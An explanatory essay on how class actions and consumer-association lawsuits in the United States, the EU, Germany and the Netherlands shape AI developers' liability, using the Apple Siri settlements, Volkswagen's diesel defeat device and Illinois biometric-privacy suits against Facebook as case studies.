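# How class actions and association lawsuits in different countries affect AI developers

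## How mass claims work in the United States, the European Union and Germany

Collective redress means any procedure that resolves many people's similar claims in one case. The best-known form is the American class action, in which one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. The federal rule behind it dates from 1937 and took its modern form in 1966. European Union law provides for representative actions, which an approved organisation has to bring on consumers' behalf. Germany has long let associations sue to stop unlawful business conduct, and since 2023 it has also let them claim money for consumers.

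AI developers now face claims under all of these procedures. Claimants have sued over face recognition, the use of copyrighted works and users' posts as training data, and chatbots that talked with people who later harmed themselves. The same conduct can cost a developer billions in one country and little more than legal fees in another, because national rules differ on who may sue and whose losses count. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but whether mass claims give AI developers that reason depends partly on the rules of procedure.

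### Why small losses go unchallenged

Suppose a company wrongly costs each of its ten million users €100. A user who sues alone has to find a lawyer, wait months or years and, in most European countries, risk paying the company's lawyers as well as their own if the case fails. It is sensible not to sue for €100, and hardly anyone does, so the company pays for almost none of the €1 billion in damage.

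Families often sue alone over severe harm, such as the death of a child, and lawyers often take these cases because the damages can be large. When hundreds of families sue over the same product, courts may handle their lawsuits together as a mass tort, but each family keeps its own case and has to prove its own loss.

AI products can cause both sorts of harm, and they are unusually likely to spread it thinly across many people. One model serves millions of people, so a flaw in it or a false promise in its advertising reaches all of them in much the same form. Training is similar, because a developer gathers the posts or pictures of millions of people in one operation, and each person's contribution is tiny. Many of those people never learn that their data was used, and those who do would struggle to say what it was worth. BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from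 the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, reports that speakers at a University of Amsterdam conference considered individual lawsuits impractical for harms from the use of personal data and from AI training, because these harms are so dispersed and hard to quantify.

That argument also points to a difficulty for mass claims, because losses that can't be measured for one person can't be added up for ten million. Some American statutes avoid this problem by setting a fixed sum per violation, called statutory damages, that claimants can collect without proving any loss. European consumer law mostly lacks such sums, so claimants there usually have to show some damage and justify the amount.

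### The United States: one person sues for all

Anyone who belongs to the affected group can start a class action. They need a lawyer who will take the case, but they don't need an organisation behind them or prior approval from an authority. The complaint names a few class representatives. The final judgment generally binds the other members too, although they take no part and some may not know that they have a claim.

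Filing on behalf of everyone does not yet make it a case about everyone. A judge has to agree to that in a decision called certification, and the test is in Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Every class must meet four conditions:

- **Numerosity:** the class has so many members that bringing them all into court by name is impracticable.
- **Commonality:** the members share questions of law or fact.
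- **Typicality:** the representatives' claims are typical of the claims of the class.
- **Adequacy:** the representatives will protect the interests of the class fairly and competently.

Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 23*, a law firm's summary of the rule, lists in paragraph (b)(3) two further conditions that a class seeking damages normally has to meet. Common questions must predominate over questions that differ from member to member, and a class action must be superior to other ways of deciding the dispute. Paragraph (b)(2) covers classes seeking an injunction (a court order to stop or change conduct), and paragraph (b)(1) covers situations in which separate lawsuits could end in contradictory results.

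Whether an AI case can proceed as a class action tends to depend mostly on predominance, the requirement that questions common to the class outweigh individual ones. Whether a phone maker advertised a feature that did not exist is a question with the same answer for every buyer. But why a teenager came to harm after months of conversation with a chatbot has to be worked out separately for each teenager, which is one reason lawyers usually bring such claims as separate injury lawsuits.

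Certification matters so much because a company that faced one person's claim for $100 may then face ten million such claims, and many companies would rather settle at that point than go to trial. In a damages case, everyone who fits the class definition is included unless they opt out. To give members a real chance to do so, the claimants' side must provide the best notice practicable, including individual notice to the members it can identify.

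The lawyers usually work for a share of whatever they win, and the judge has to approve that share. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had settled claims that its voice assistant Siri eavesdropped on users for $95 million. The lawyers could ask for up to $29.6 million of that, or about 31%, for fees and expenses. If a class action fails, each side usually bears its own legal costs, though some statutes provide otherwise. Class members therefore risk almost nothing, because the law firm bears the risk of years of unpaid work.

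This makes class lawyers entrepreneurs who look for violations without waiting for a regulator or charity to act. It also gives them a reason to settle quickly, because a deal that pays them well and the members poorly can suit both them and the defendant. Absent members can't object to negotiations they don't know about. To guard against such deals, a class settlement takes effect only if the judge finds it fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge normally gives preliminary approval first. Members then receive notice and can file a claim, leave the class or object before a final hearing. How well this protects members in practice depends on how closely the judge examines the deal, since by then both sides in the courtroom want it approved.

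### The European Union: minimum rules and national choices

European lawmakers wanted collective redress without profit-driven litigation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) requires every member state to offer a procedure for representative actions, with safeguards against abusive litigation. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2022 and apply those laws from June 2023. BEUC reported that by June 2026 Spain was the only state that had not finished doing so. By then, the Spanish parliament had postponed its deadline for amendments 49 times.

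Injured users and law firms cannot bring a representative action themselves, because only a qualified entity can. This is a consumer organisation or public body that a member state has approved for the purpose. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, have worked publicly for consumers for at least twelve months, be independent of businesses with an economic stake in the lawsuit, and publish its sources of funding. For domestic lawsuits, each state sets its own criteria within limits and may approve an organisation for a single case.

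The qualified entity can sue only over violations of the EU laws listed in an annex to the Directive. The long list includes the rules on unfair contract terms, misleading commercial practices, defective products and privacy in electronic communications. Later legislation added the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms.

The entity can seek injunctions and redress measures. An injunction stops the practice but does not compensate the people affected. The entity can seek one without any consumer signing up and without proving that anyone lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A redress measure gives consumers compensation, repair, replacement, a lower price, a refund or a way out of the contract. The Directive only provides a way to claim these remedies together, so they must already exist in EU or national law.

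The European Union lets each member state decide the most consequential question, whether consumers must opt in to a redress claim or are included unless they opt out, as in the United States. Consumers who live outside the country of the court must always opt in. A Dutch or Portuguese court can therefore include millions of local residents by default, but under the Directive no court can do the same for the whole Union. A company that has harmed 100 million Europeans will not face one case of that size unless a very large number of them opt in.

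In redress cases, the Directive follows the usual European rule that the losing side pays the winner's costs, as set out in national law. Individual consumers do not pay these costs, except in rare cases where their own misconduct caused the expense. The qualified entity, a non-profit body, therefore carries a financial risk that an American class representative usually does not. Member states must make sure that costs do not prevent entities from suing, for instance through public funding, lower court fees or legal aid, but they decide how much support is enough. They may also allow a modest entry fee for consumers. Outside investors may finance a case where national law permits it, as long as they do not steer it.

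A court or public authority must approve any redress settlement. It has to refuse one that breaks mandatory law or contains unenforceable terms. Each member state decides whether the court or authority may also refuse an unfair settlement, and whether consumers can reject a settlement negotiated for them. BEUC compared the 26 national laws and found that around a third provide both protections, including those of the Netherlands, Belgium and Poland. Roughly another third provide only the fairness check. The rest at most let consumers reject the settlement, and a few, including those of Italy and Austria, appear to provide neither protection.

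The larger claims are becoming more common. CMS's *European Class Action Report 2025* (2025) counted 97 new collective claims for damages in Europe in 2024, down from 135 in 2023 but up from 69 in 2019. Opt-out claims had grown by 300% since 2019. CMS is an international law firm that writes for companies worried about such claims, and its count includes older national procedures and Britain, which is outside the Directive. The count therefore shows the overall trend fairly well but is a poor measure of what the Directive itself has achieved.

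### Germany, and the Dutch contrast

German law keeps the two remedies in separate statutes, and the difference between them explains much about the outcomes of German cases against AI developers.

The older route is the injunction under the Unterlassungsklagengesetz (UKlaG), the act on actions for injunctions. Under association standing, a listed association can sue over unlawful conduct without having suffered any harm itself. The list of laws that associations can enforce this way has had 57 entries since the Bundestag's *Verbandsklagenrichtlinienumsetzungsgesetz* (2023), the German law that implements the Directive. They include the product liability act, the rules on digital products, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation), so far as it protects consumers. A small listed consumer group can therefore sue a large developer directly over what it does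 with its users' data.

A typical case starts with a letter in which the association warns the company and asks for a written undertaking to stop, with a penalty for each repeat violation. Many disputes end there. If the company refuses, the association goes to court, where it can ask for a provisional order if the matter is urgent. A company that ignores the resulting injunction faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Nobody receives compensation, but since 2023 a pending lawsuit has paused the limitation period for consumers' own claims from the same violation, whether or not they have signed up for anything.

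For money there is the redress action (Abhilfeklage) under the Verbraucherrechtedurchsetzungsgesetz, or VDuG, the consumer rights enforcement act, which forms the core of the 2023 law. The claimant must be a listed consumer association that takes no more than 5% of its funds from businesses, or a qualified entity from another EU country. The case then runs as follows:

1. The association files at a higher regional court, normally the one for the district where the company has its seat. It has to make plausible that the claims of at least 50 consumers may be at stake. It must also meet the similarity requirement, the rule that the claims must be essentially of the same kind, which means that they arise from the same or comparable events and turn on the same questions of fact and law.
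2. Consumers sign up in a public register at the Federal Office of Justice. They can do so until three weeks after the end of the oral hearing. Very small businesses, with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, can sign up too.
3. If the association wins on the principle, the court issues a basic judgment. It defines who is entitled and what proof they need, and it gives the sum for each person or a formula for working it out.
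4. The court then invites both sides to settle. If they fail, it issues a final judgment and orders the company to pay a total sum, which the court may estimate, to an independent administrator.
5. The administrator checks each registered claim and pays the valid ones. Whatever is left over goes back to the company.

Several of these rules favour consumers. The late deadline lets people follow the entire hearing before they decide whether to join, although the judgment comes at least six weeks after the hearing ends. The company pays for the administrator, and the association can ask for more money if the total turns out too small. Other rules favour the company. It can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice without permission, first against the basic judgment and again against the final one, so a determined defendant can delay payment for years. Unclaimed money also returns to the company,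 so it pays less if few people claim.

The VDuG also keeps an older procedure, the model declaratory action (Musterfeststellungsklage), in which an association asks the court to settle only the shared questions of fact and law. Each consumer must still obtain any money separately.

The losing side pays the court and lawyers' fees under both statutes. Those fees depend on the value of the dispute, which German law caps at €250,000 for injunctions and €300,000 for redress actions. An association that demands €50 million for consumers therefore risks only the costs of a €300,000 lawsuit. The cap also limits what a successful association's lawyers can recover from the other side, and an outside funder may take no more than 10% of what the company has to pay. These rules would give an American class action lawyer little incentive to sue. German litigation depends largely on which cases publicly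 funded consumer groups have the staff for and are willing to bring.

In Germany, registered consumers have a month to withdraw from a settlement. The court must also consider their interests and may approve the settlement only if it finds the terms appropriate. Because this is close to a fairness review, BEUC seems too harsh in placing Germany among the countries that let consumers leave a settlement but do not expressly let the court reject an unfair one.

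The Netherlands has gone much further towards the American model. Under the WAMCA, the Dutch law on mass damages in force since 2020, a foundation can claim damages for an entire group, and Dutch residents are usually included unless they opt out. The court has to approve any settlement, and members then get a second chance to leave. In June 2026, BEUC reported, the foundation SOMI sued Snapchat over harmful content and its use of personal data, asking for up to €1,000 for each user. Snapchat has more than six million users in the Netherlands. By CMS's count, the opt-out claims filed there from 2016 to 2024 add up to some €36 billion, about 85% of it against technology companies. These are the amounts claimants demand and are a poor guide to what courts will award, but even a small chance of a very large award is worth a developer's attention.

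### What the sign-up rule does to a company's sums

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice between opt-in and opt-out can matter. A flaw in an AI assistant costs each of its ten million users €100. The developer could have prevented the flaw before launch with a €100 million safeguard.

If a lawsuit includes all ten million users, at €100 each, the developer's exposure is €1 billion. The €100 million safeguard then pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing by more than ten percentage points, for example from 25% to 10%. If the lawsuit includes only users who sign up, and 2% do, the exposure is €20 million. The safeguard would then cost five times what it saves, even if it turned a certain loss into a certain win.

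More generally, let *N* be the number of users, *L* the loss for each, *s* the share of users the lawsuit includes, *C* the cost of the safeguard and *d* the drop in the chance of losing. The safeguard is worth building when

*d* × *s* × *N* × *L* > *C*

Since *d* cannot be larger than 1, at least 10% of the users in this example would have to sign up before the lawsuit could justify the safeguard. If the safeguard cuts the chance of losing by 30 percentage points, a third would have to sign up. The users lose €1 billion under either rule.

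The 2% turnout is hypothetical but plausible. In the Siri eavesdropping settlement, 3% to 5% of eligible consumers were expected to file a claim, according to court documents, and they only had to ask for money that Apple had already agreed to pay. Consumers who register at the start of a German redress action, by contrast, may never be paid.

The same settlement also gives a reason not to read too much into the €1 billion. According to Fortune, the consumers' lawyers had estimated that Apple could owe roughly $1.5 billion if it lost at trial, and it settled for about 6% of that. A settlement reflects, among other things, how likely both sides think the defendant is to lose, and a company that puts its chance of losing at 6% cannot lower it by ten percentage points. In the example, such a company would skip the safeguard under the American rule too. Opt-out makes large exposure possible,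 but a company will act on it only if it has a credible chance of losing.

Statutory damages can have the opposite effect. If each user in the example received a fixed €1,000 regardless of loss, the exposure would rise to €10 billion, and a safeguard that cut the risk of defeat by just over one percentage point would pay for itself. Supporters would say that only statutory damages can make companies careful about harms that nobody can measure. Critics would object that companies will spend more on avoiding lawsuits than the harm is worth, or will drop useful products altogether. Either side can be right in a given case, depending largely on how close the fixed sum is to the real loss.

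The formula doesn't cover injunctions, because they award no money and their effect doesn't depend on how many people take part. An injunction costs a company whatever the forbidden practice would have earned, plus the expense of rebuilding the product. For a developer whose next model needs the disputed data, that may easily exceed any compensation German consumers would sign up to claim. The example also leaves out regulators' fines and bad publicity, either of which can change a company's behavior when no lawsuit would.

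### Apple's $250 million for AI features that came late

A recent American mass claim concerned Apple's AI features. When Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024, it advertised a much more capable Siri as part of its Apple Intelligence package, but the new Siri was not ready. Buyers sued, and the first lawsuit dates from 19 March 2025, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they accused Apple of promoting AI features that did not yet exist and misleading them into buying the phones.

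In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a consumer lawsuit over Siri, without admitting fault. The class includes everyone in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or a 15 Pro Max there between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than for resale. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* puts the number of owners at roughly 36 million. In Germany each of those buyers would have had to register to be included.

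The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July, applies the conditions of Rule 23 in a single paragraph. The judge certified the class only for the purposes of the settlement with Apple, so the two sides never litigated certification, and Apple can contest it from the beginning if the deal collapses. More than sixty named buyers represent the rest. Five other named plaintiffs and their law firm objected that the settlement paid everyone alike although some members' claims were worth far more than others', and suggested dividing the class. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the promised Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. A plain product promise like this is close to ideal for a class action, but few disputes over AI will be as uniform.

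Buyers who do nothing get no money and lose their claim. To keep their right to sue, buyers each have to send in a signed opt-out request, since the court does not accept mass opt-outs.

The standard payment is $25 per device, and it can rise to $95 if few people claim. Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that the class lawyers estimated in November that claimants would probably get at least $61, unless filings jump before the deadline of 21 December 2026. That estimate implies that few owners will claim, since $250 million would cover only about 4.1 million payments of $61, or roughly one for every nine owners. The actual number must be lower because lawyers' fees will come out of the fund.

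Apple, though, pays $250 million, about $7 for each owner, however many of them file a claim. The court's schedule describes the fund as non-reversionary, meaning that unclaimed money does not go back to the company. Under the German rule on leftover money, 4.1 million claims at the standard $25 would have cost Apple around $100 million. The cost could have been lower still, because buyers would have had to register at the start, before any payment was on offer.

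Buyers will not be paid before 2027. According to MacRumors (2026), the judge will decide on the settlement and the lawyers' fees at the final hearing on 24 February.

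## Volkswagen's diesel software: one defect under several systems

Apple's settlement covers only American buyers, so we can only guess what German buyers would have received. Volkswagen's diesel scandal lets us compare actual payments across countries. Volkswagen sold about eleven million cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and owners or consumer groups sued it in at least a dozen countries.

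### What the software did

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and respiratory disease. An engine emits less of them if it feeds part of its exhaust back into the cylinders, but reducing emissions can lower performance or fuel economy. Authorities approve a new model after a test in which the car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) described how the software worked in its 2020 judgment against Volkswagen, *Urteil VI ZR 252/19*. The software recognised the driving pattern of the official emissions test and switched to a mode that recirculated more exhaust. It recirculated less in normal driving, so emissions rose. The cars met the European limit only in the test mode. On American roads they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Regulators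 call such software a defeat device. Buyers had no way of noticing it, since the cars drove normally and had passed the test.

### The United States: refunds after about a year

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating. The Justice Department sued on the EPA's behalf in January 2016, and in March the FTC sued over the company's "clean diesel" advertising. Owners also sued. A federal court in California handled their cases together, and a committee of lawyers negotiated for all the owners.

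In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over nearly 500,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. Up to $10.03 billion was for owners and lessees, and the rest was for cutting pollution and promoting electric cars and other zero-emission vehicles. Owners could sell their cars back at their retail value in September 2015, just before the news broke, or keep them and have them modified if regulators approved a fix. Volkswagen also paid compensation of between $5,100 and $10,000 per car, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Consumers Received $9.8 Billion in Volkswagen Diesel Settlements* (2020).

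The FTC's first order dates from 25 October 2016, 13 months after the EPA's accusation. According to the FTC's *Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020), by July 2020 Volkswagen had repaid consumers more than $9.5 billion and made payments on over 88% of some 550,000 cars, including those with larger engines. That is roughly $19,600 for each car it made payments on. Most of that sum paid for the car itself, because 86% of the people who had the choice returned theirs.

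The 88% turnout is far higher than the 3% to 5% expected in the Siri eavesdropping settlement. The sums at stake probably explain much of the difference, since people are more likely to respond to an offer worth thousands of dollars. The FTC also credits its own orders, which required more thorough notice than many private settlements do.

### Germany: one settlement and tens of thousands of lawsuits

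The German motor transport authority, the KBA, also acted quickly, ordering Volkswagen on 15 October 2015 to remove the software. The company developed updates to repair the cars, but owners received no money. Volkswagen maintained that German law gave them no basis for compensation (Carrier Management, 2020). Until late 2018, owners who disagreed had to sue individually.

On 1 November 2018 vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, brought a model declaratory action against Volkswagen, using a procedure that was new at the time. Owners could register for free and without a lawyer. If vzbv won, each owner would still have to sue for compensation, and vzbv (2018) warned owners that they would also be bound if it lost. Even so, the register held about 446,000 entries by the deadline of 29 September 2019, the day before the first hearing.

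Volkswagen and vzbv settled on 28 February 2020, before any judgment. Volkswagen offered owners between €1,350 and €6,257 depending on the car's model and age, averaging about 15% of the purchase price, according to vzbv (2020). The owners kept their cars. Only about 262,500 people qualified, because vzbv's *Rahmenvereinbarung* excluded those who had withdrawn their registration, bought their car after 2015 or lived abroad when they bought it. Volkswagen admitted no liability. In return, vzbv dropped the action and promised not to bring another model action over these cars.

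According to *Litigation*, a note in Volkswagen's 2020 annual report, some 245,000 owners accepted the settlement, for about €770 million in total. That is an average of about €3,140 each. The Federal Court put the number of affected cars sold in Germany at a million or more, so the settlement covered at most a quarter of them.

Volkswagen insisted that owners decide by 20 April, about two weeks before the Federal Court was due to hear its first case on the software. On 25 May the court ruled for the buyer, who had paid €31,490 for a used Volkswagen in 2014. He could return the car and get his money back, minus a deduction for the use he had had from it:

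deduction = price × kilometres driven ÷ kilometres the car had left when he bought it

He had driven 52,229 kilometres, and the appeal court estimated that the car had 280,000 left when he bought it. The deduction was therefore about €5,874, and he received €25,616.

Volkswagen had deliberately deceived the regulator to get its cars approved, and the court treated this as equivalent to deceiving the buyers who relied on that approval. It also held that a buyer can suffer a loss even if the car was worth its price, because the deception led him into a contract he would not otherwise have made. That reasoning could help buyers of other products with hidden faults, who often struggle to show that they lost money.

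The owners who settled therefore gave up their claims five weeks before the court confirmed that buyers like them had valid claims. The settlement was not necessarily a bad bargain, because the court added in July 2020 that the deduction can reduce a claim to zero, so people who had driven a great deal might have won nothing. The head of vzbv, Klaus Müller, conceded at the time that the offer was "not generous" but considered it the most the federation could get.

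About 60,000 individual lawsuits over these engines were pending when the court ruled, according to Autoflotte's *BGH zum VW-Abgasskandal* (2020). The ruling helped Volkswagen settle many of them, and Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* lists roughly 5,000 remaining German suits over its various diesel engines. So many people sued individually because each stood to recover thousands of euros, far more than most users of a faulty app would.

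### France and the rest of Europe

French owners are still waiting for a result from the group action that the consumer association CLCV filed in September 2020 on behalf of up to a million owners and lessees. A court declared the action admissible in March 2025, and a court in Soissons is due to hear it in 2027. Owners don't have to sign up until there is a final judgment.

In April 2021 the court of appeal in Pau awarded an individual French owner €4,000, the first French award of its kind according to CLCV's *Dieselgate* (2021). On 5 May 2026 the same court ruled that Volkswagen Group France and Volkswagen Bank had failed to deliver cars that conformed to the contract. The ruling concerned nearly 950,000 vehicles, and according to BEUC the court also found harm to consumers' collective interests.

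The court ordered Volkswagen to pay €100,000, about ten cents per car. AFP's *French court convicts VW for 'consumer harm' in 'Dieselgate' scandal* (2026) quotes the company's French arm calling the judgment "an isolated ruling" and disputing that consumers suffered any harm. The judgment does not decide the group action, though it should help CLCV argue its case.

The table compares these results with those of other countries. Most of the additional figures come from *Italian drivers win on Dieselgate* (2026), a comparison by Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations. The exact Italian total is from Euroconsumers' *New Chapter in the Dieselgate Saga* (2026), and the Belgian terms are from a survey of European class actions by the law firm Houthoff. The averages are simple divisions. The last column shows the time from September 2015 to the first payments, or to the deal where no payment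 date was available.

| Country | Owners paid | Average payment | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 484,000 cars | $19,600, including cars returned | 1 |
| Germany (model action) | 245,000 | €3,140 | 4½ |
| Australia | 43,000 | A$2,800 | 4½ |
| United Kingdom | 90,000 | £2,140 | about 7 |
| Belgium | up to 320,000 eligible | 5% of the purchase price | 9½ |
| Italy | 46,740 | €917 | 10½ |
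| France (group action) | none yet | – | 11 so far |
| Spain | none yet | – | 11 so far |
| Portugal | none | – | case lost |

### How much of the gap comes from the class action

An American owner who returned a car got its full pre-scandal value plus several thousand dollars, more than three years before most Germans were offered 15%. The American class action lawyers worked alongside the government. The FTC says the private class settlements largely tracked or supplemented its own orders. The agency has an interest in taking credit, but the government did have leverage that no consumer had. A car with a defeat device cannot be certified for sale in the United States, and the June 2016 deal did not settle civil penalties or possible criminal charges. Volkswagen also had to take back or modify 85% of the 2.0-litre cars or pay more. It would probably have paid American owners a great deal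 even without their class action.

The cars were also harder to fix in the United States, where emission limits were stricter. In Europe, the KBA accepted software updates as a fix. US regulators had not yet approved any modification when the American parties settled, so a buyback was the obvious remedy. Volkswagen still maintains that the software was unlawful only under US law. The American payments would likely have been higher even under identical court procedures.

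The German delay is easier to trace to procedure. The German settlement came 53 months after the EPA's accusation, and for the first 37 of those months German owners had no collective action to join. Once vzbv could file, it reached a deal in 16 months, although an approaching Federal Court hearing in a case brought by individual owners also helped.

Comparisons within Europe are easier to interpret, because the same EU emission limits applied everywhere and no American prosecutor was involved. Yet owners in Italy received about €900 each, while owners in Portugal received nothing. The Portuguese case failed on procedural grounds after eight years, and the consumer group says it cannot afford another. In Spain a court awarded each owner €3,000 in 2021, but Volkswagen appealed successfully and the case had to start again before a different court.

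Opt-out cases did not guarantee owners a better result. Volkswagen's 2020 report describes both the Belgian and the Portuguese cases as opt-out, yet Belgian owners got 5% of the price and Portuguese owners got nothing, while German owners who had signed up got 15%. How much each owner receives depends more on national contract law and on how strong the claim looks when the parties negotiate than on whether the case is opt-out.

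The German regulator ordered Volkswagen to remove the software three years before vzbv filed its action, so the action cannot explain the repair. It is harder to say whether the prospect of lawsuits could have prevented the cheating. According to Volkswagen, managers who learned the cause of the excess emissions in the summer of 2015 expected manageable costs, partly because a law firm had advised that US authorities had settled similar cases amicably. If so, earlier enforcement had not led the company to expect to pay billions. But this account is self-serving. Investors are claiming about €8.6 billion from Volkswagen, arguing that it should have warned them sooner, and its defence is stronger if the danger looked small at the time.

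### How Germany changed its procedure

vzbv saw the settlement as a success that also exposed a weakness in the model action. In vzbv's *Jahresbericht 2020* (2021), Müller pointed out that only the settlement had spared Volkswagen's customers from having to sue individually after the model action, and he urged the government to implement the new EU Directive quickly. The Bundestag implemented it in 2023 with the redress action.

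The new procedure would have suited the diesel case better in some respects. Owners would not have had to register before the first hearing, when they knew little about their chances. The Federal Court's deduction formula uses only a price and some mileage figures, so an administrator could have applied it to every registered car. But Volkswagen could have appealed twice, and the basic legal question might not have reached the Federal Court any sooner.

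Low turnout remains the main weakness of actions under the new law. Houthoff counts 11 so far, fewer than observers expected. In one against Amazon over its Prime service, 123,000 of 2.1 million affected consumers signed up, or about 6%. Saxony's consumer association considers that too few to compensate for the harm, and has announced a separate lawsuit to strip Amazon of up to €2 billion in profits, which would go to the federal budget.

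### Faults that outsiders cannot see

None of these lawsuits uncovered the cheating. A May 2014 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, drew attention to high emissions from some Volkswagen diesels in the United States. Volkswagen admitted the cause to American regulators in September 2015, and the owners' claims followed.

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyses the code of the defeat devices and blames the design of the official test, which was the same every time, so a car could recognise it, and measured only what came out of the exhaust. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," co-author Kirill Levchenko said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, referring to tests on rollers.

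US carmakers have to give the EPA a list of every function that can alter the emission controls and justify each one, according to ICCT (2016). The rule did not stop Volkswagen from hiding its software, but it makes the concealment itself an offence that a regulator can prove. European rules on disclosure and penalties were different. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the legal limit, the University of Michigan reports. The manufacturers of these models argued that their software qualified for an exemption, and there was no outcry comparable to the one over Volkswagen.

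The software update meant to repair the cars is also in dispute. The environmental association Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged the KBA's approval of the update for some older Golf Plus cars because the new software still reduced exhaust recirculation at certain outdoor temperatures. An administrative court largely agreed with the association in 2023, and a higher court dismissed appeals by Volkswagen and the KBA in September 2025. Both are now trying to take the case to the Federal Administrative Court.

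## Face recognition: Facebook and Clearview AI under the Illinois biometric privacy law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets people collect statutory damages for a face scan they did not agree to. The law sets the amount because a face scan has no purchase price that courts could start from, as they could with Volkswagen's cars. Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap have paid a total of $877 million to settle class actions under BIPA.

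### What a violation costs

BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand, retina or iris. The text reproduced in PocketLaw's *740 ILCS 14/1* forbids private companies to collect them unless they first tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release.

The law gets its force from its section on lawsuits, Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, which lets any "aggrieved" person sue. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or their actual loss if that is higher. The winner can also recover lawyers' fees and ask for an injunction. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that a violation is enough to make someone "aggrieved", so claimants need not show any further harm.

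The potential damages grow quickly with the number of users. Facebook's case covered about 6.9 million people in Illinois. The table shows what a total defeat could have cost the company if the law counted one violation per person or one per scan. The per-scan figure assumes, hypothetically, that each user appeared in ten photos.

| What counts as a violation | Negligent | Reckless or intentional |
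|---|---|---|
| Each person | $6.9 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Each scan, ten per person | $69 billion | $345 billion |

In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court chose the second way of counting, by four votes to three, in a case against the fast-food chain White Castle. *Each Scan an Accrual* (Jaworski and Herman, 2023) points out that the judges acknowledged the company's estimate that it might owe up to $17 billion, but considered themselves bound by the wording of the statute. According to Inside Class Actions, the court left trial judges discretion over the amount of statutory damages, up to $5,000 per violation.

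Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA amendment applies retroactively*). On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, applied that limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) calls the decision critical for companies that face such lawsuits.

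The amendment helps employers whose staff clock in by fingerprint far more than it helps consumer platforms. Under the White Castle ruling, an employer with 100 workers who each scanned a finger 500 times a year faced at least $50 million in damages for one year. That employer now faces $100,000. A platform with 6.9 million users still faces at least $6.9 billion if it loses.

### Facebook's settlement

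Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature searched uploaded photos for faces and proposed names for them. To do this, Facebook stored a template of each user's face. Illinois users sued in 2015, saying that Facebook had not asked their permission. The court certified a class of Illinois users for whom Facebook had created and stored a template after 7 June 2011.

Facebook first argued that Illinois law did not apply because its terms of use chose California law. The judge held a hearing on the evidence and rejected this argument. If Facebook had won, any company could have escaped BIPA by choosing another state's law in its terms. Facebook then argued that a privacy violation without further harm could not support a federal lawsuit. The trial court and the appeals court both disagreed, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case.

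The two sides settled for $550 million three days before a conference to schedule the trial, but Judge James Donato rejected the deal. He objected to the large discount on the statutory damages, the broad release of claims and the planned notice to users, and he doubted that Facebook would have to change much. The revised deal, which he approved in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2021), raised the payment to $650 million. Facebook also agreed to turn off face recognition for users who had not consented and to delete class members' stored templates unless they expressly agreed to let Facebook keep them.

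Almost 1.6 million people, about 22% of the class, filed claims, and each was due at least $345. According to the Northern District of California, 4% to 9% is typical of consumer class actions. The size of the payment must have helped, but so did the parties' outreach. Facebook put notices in users' news feeds, and the lawyers got Google to move 5.7 million emails out of spam folders. On the advice of a behavioural economist, the claims website required anyone leaving without filing to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others.

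As in Apple's Siri settlement, the number of people who filed claims did not change the total the company paid. Facebook paid about $94 per class member, or 9% of the minimum it would have owed after a complete loss at trial. Two objectors thought this was far too little, putting the class's chance of winning at 15% or more and valuing the case at $1.88 billion. Donato replied that the 15% was "just a number pulled out of thin air".

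In the Facebook case, a jury might have found that the scans took place on servers outside Illinois, or that the software analysed photographs, which BIPA exempts, without scanning "face geometry". A verdict of several billion dollars might also not have survived an appeal, because some courts hold that statutory damages far out of proportion to the harm violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Some judges have refused to certify classes for that reason. Judge Donato called this outcome dubious because it protects a company from liability on the ground that its misconduct was widespread. But the possibility of such rulings lowers what any defendant with millions of users will offer to settle, so the figures in the table overstate the amount such a company really risks paying.

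### Why Facebook switched the feature off

On 2 November 2021, eight months after the final approval, Facebook's parent company Meta announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook worldwide and delete more than a billion templates. The timing is consistent with the common view that the lawsuit caused the shutdown, but the settlement did not require one, and BIPA doesn't forbid scanning people who have agreed to it.

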